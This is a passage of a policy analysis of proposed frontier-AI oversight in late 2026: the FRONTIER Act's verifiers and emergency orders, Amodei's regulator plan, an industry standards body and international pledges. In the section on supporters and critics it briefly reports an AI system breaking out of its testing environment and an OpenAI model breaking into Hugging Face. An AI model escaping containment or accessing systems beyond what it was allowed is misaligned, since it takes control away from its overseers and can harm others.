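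ARI, which has proposed federal minimum standards for safety frameworks, criticizes the bill for leaving developers to do this cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a high-risk model. ARI is right about the release decision but less accurate about the analysis, because an IVO would make its own judgment of the very large developers. The criticism applies fully to companies in the middle tier, whose auditors would not examine whether their safeguards are adequate.

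### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

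The Secretary could issue a provisional order quickly, but it would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Every order would have to describe the conduct that creates the risk and state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. The letter to Anthropic that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June did not include either of these.

The bill would also make these orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control order on that ground would be unenforceable. But officials might still restrict a model for a different stated reason, such as the risk of foreign espionage. A provisional order would be largely immune from court review, and could keep a model off the market for more than twice the 18 days that Anthropic's models were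 under export controls.

This power still isn't a release threshold. If a model had inadequate safeguards but didn't present an imminent catastrophe, the developer could release it over its IVO's objections unless the Under Secretary's rules required a correction first.

### Supporters, critics and a stalled Congress

When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Both statements appear in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan said Americans deserved confidence that companies were developing the most powerful models responsibly, which suggests she doesn't think companies' own assurances provide it.

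Some specialists viewed the bill much more favourably after its sponsors rewrote the draft. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the Great American AI Act "net-negative as written" but called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases argued that federal third-party evaluation would build capacity beyond the executive branch's hurried efforts. Fathom praises the bill for holding companies and verifiers to one public standard without writing today's test methods into law. Fathom spent two years developing the IVO model, so its view is informed, but it also has a stake in the model's success.

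Even supporters of the FRONTIER Act found gaps in it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. As introduced, the bill would make developers report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the government would therefore see a great deal but could act only on large events.

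*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, points out that the bill gives the Under Secretary a long list of duties but authorises no budget for the office. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them. An underfunded office would have trouble repeating an IVO's tests or telling a careful licence application from a superficial one.

The most serious political objection, raised by ARI, is that the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports this. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed an IVO the same day, existing developers would then have another year to hire one. The first adequacy assessment might therefore come about 18 months after the law passed. Compliance audits would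 begin within a year, so the gap would mostly affect judgments about adequacy.

It is also unclear which state laws would survive. States could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers related to catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. King takes this to mean new state laws. But Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, and a developer might argue in court that it counts as new.

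The bill remained a proposal in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and is pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

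### A regulator that could refuse

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further than the bill. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if designed badly. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

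Under Amodei's plan, the testers could work for a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In either case, the state would make the final decision. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which seems wise after the June dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

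Amodei says Anthropic did not ask for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, the form of the risks and the best way to test for them were uncertain. A detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. He thinks the discovery that its Mythos Preview model posed real cybersecurity risks changed the situation. This account is reasonable, but it also means Anthropic argued for lighter rules while its own thresholds were the main check on its models.

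Some senators have proposed compulsory tests too. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before selling them. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would introduce tests before release but keep incident reporting voluntary, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

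ARI's federal minimum standards would be a smaller change. Developers would keep their frameworks, but every framework would have to meet a common minimum. This might be easier to pass than a licensing system, and it would deal with the worst frameworks first. Its value would depend on whether the minimum included a level of danger or only a list of subjects to discuss. The FRONTIER Act leaves the same question to its Under Secretary.

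### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, preferred a body closer to the industry. In July he publicly called for an AI standards body (Deutscher 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). His model was FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the three companies' joint plan to his proposal.

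Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Later that month the project had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

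*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight of the body, but decided to go ahead without the government after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. This account comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, and Stan had not confirmed it independently. If it is right, the companies didn't set out to avoid federal oversight, though the body would still lack it.

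Stan reports that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Common test standards would be useful, because each company now words and measures its thresholds differently. But the companies could adopt identical tests and still keep their own thresholds, because a standard for running a biology test doesn't establish which result is too dangerous.

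Certifying auditors raises a sharper conflict of interest, because the companies' own body would decide who was fit to audit them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would decide which organisations were fit to assess a very large developer. Independent board members could reduce the conflict, but only if they had enough votes to certify an auditor the companies disliked.

Unlike FINRA, the Authority would also have no government supervisor and no power to shut a firm out of the market, so a developer could ignore it and keep selling its models. Meta may well do so, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

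As of late September, the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They were still considering candidates for chief executive and had not set out how the body would enforce its standards.

| Plan | Who would set the danger threshold | Who would test or assess | Who could stop a release |
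|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Developer; auditor checks compliance | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer, subject to federal minimum requirements; IVO judges adequacy | Developer and IVO | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Amodei's regulator | Government, by deciding which risks are unacceptable | Government agency or authorised private testers | Government |
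| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not yet clear | Developers and certified auditors, under common standards | Not yet clear |

### International calls

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has emphasised international rules. In 2023 he and two colleagues suggested an international authority that could inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and test whether the systems met safety standards. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. According to Stan, he also asked for national and international standards for frontier AI, and OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI that improves itself.

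An international certifier would address the fear that a careful country will fall behind a careless one. But participating countries would have to let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable technology. They would also have to agree on an acceptable level of danger, which no national legislature has yet written into law.

Governments have so far agreed on less. The day before Altman spoke, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could affect thresholds if governments agree on what the checkers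 may see and what happens after a bad result.

Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to another voluntary text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles invited people involved in AI to a meeting in Scotland. The companies committed to a "human-centred approach", which would be hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test for a model.

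### Do the leading companies want rules that suit them?

Many people suspect that the proposals serve the interests of the companies behind them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could build the Authority's standards around tests they already run, which would cost them little and their competitors a good deal. A federal law that overrides the states would also spare them dealing with dozens of legislatures. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticised it too. Zuckerberg's opposition is weaker support for the suspicion, because he has his own commercial reasons to dislike a body that his competitors founded.

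The FRONTIER Act, however, would place its heaviest duties on the largest companies and none on most start-ups. A company trying to keep small rivals out of the market would want the opposite. The bill could still hurt a challenger large enough to enter the top tier, but such a company would have billions of dollars in revenue and could afford an assessor.

Amodei's plan is even harder to explain as self-interest alone, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own products. Anthropic repeated in June that the government should have such a power, even though a government order was keeping its best models offline at the time. If the reports are accurate, the companies initially wanted federal oversight of the Authority, which also suggests some willingness to be constrained.

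A company can sincerely want a rule and also profit from it. If every developer must delay a dangerous model, none loses customers by being careful. Anthropic cited the lack of such rules as a reason for weakening its promise to pause. The companies' motives therefore reveal little about whether a rule is good. A more useful test is whether somebody they don't control could decide against them. The government could do so under Amodei's plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could publicly criticise a very large developer but would need help from officials to stop it. The Authority has not yet shown that it could do either.

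The companies' lobbying will provide better evidence once lawmakers discuss specific terms. A developer that supported assigned assessors and a strict federal floor for thresholds would be much more convincing than one that supported "standards" in general and then asked Congress to remove both requirements.

### Tests that don't exist yet

All these plans rely on someone being able to tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. Amodei argues that the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules, but a risk can be clear long before anyone can measure it reliably. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold doesn't specify a score at which a model would cross it, and Cotra doubts that anyone can yet verify companies' claims about loss of control.

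The difficulty could disable the central part of the FRONTIER Act. To get a licence, an IVO must submit its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses meet the bill's standard. If the Under Secretary applied this test strictly, every applicant might fail. The duty to hire an IVO would then never begin, because the one-year deadline runs from the first licence. If the test were applied loosely, IVOs could issue official approvals based on methods that nobody had shown to work.

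Supporters have a reasonable answer. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, and he expects competing verifiers to improve their methods. The bill requires each licence applicant to explain how its methods will keep pace, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. Waiting for perfect tests would also leave the decision with developers, whose own tests are no better.

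But competition will improve the tests only if the government can recognise a better one. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply shared methods, but the FRONTIER Act dropped the funding the earlier draft had offered. More money would help most in areas such as hacking, where testers can check whether an attack worked. It would help less, at least at first, with judging whether a model would escape human control in a situation no tester had thought of.

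For those cases, the most useful part of the bill may be a modest requirement that an IVO describe in its report anything that limited its ability to assess a developer thoroughly. If the IVO concluded that no existing method could show whether a model was controllable, it would have to say so, and officials would know that a good test score did not establish that the model was controllable.
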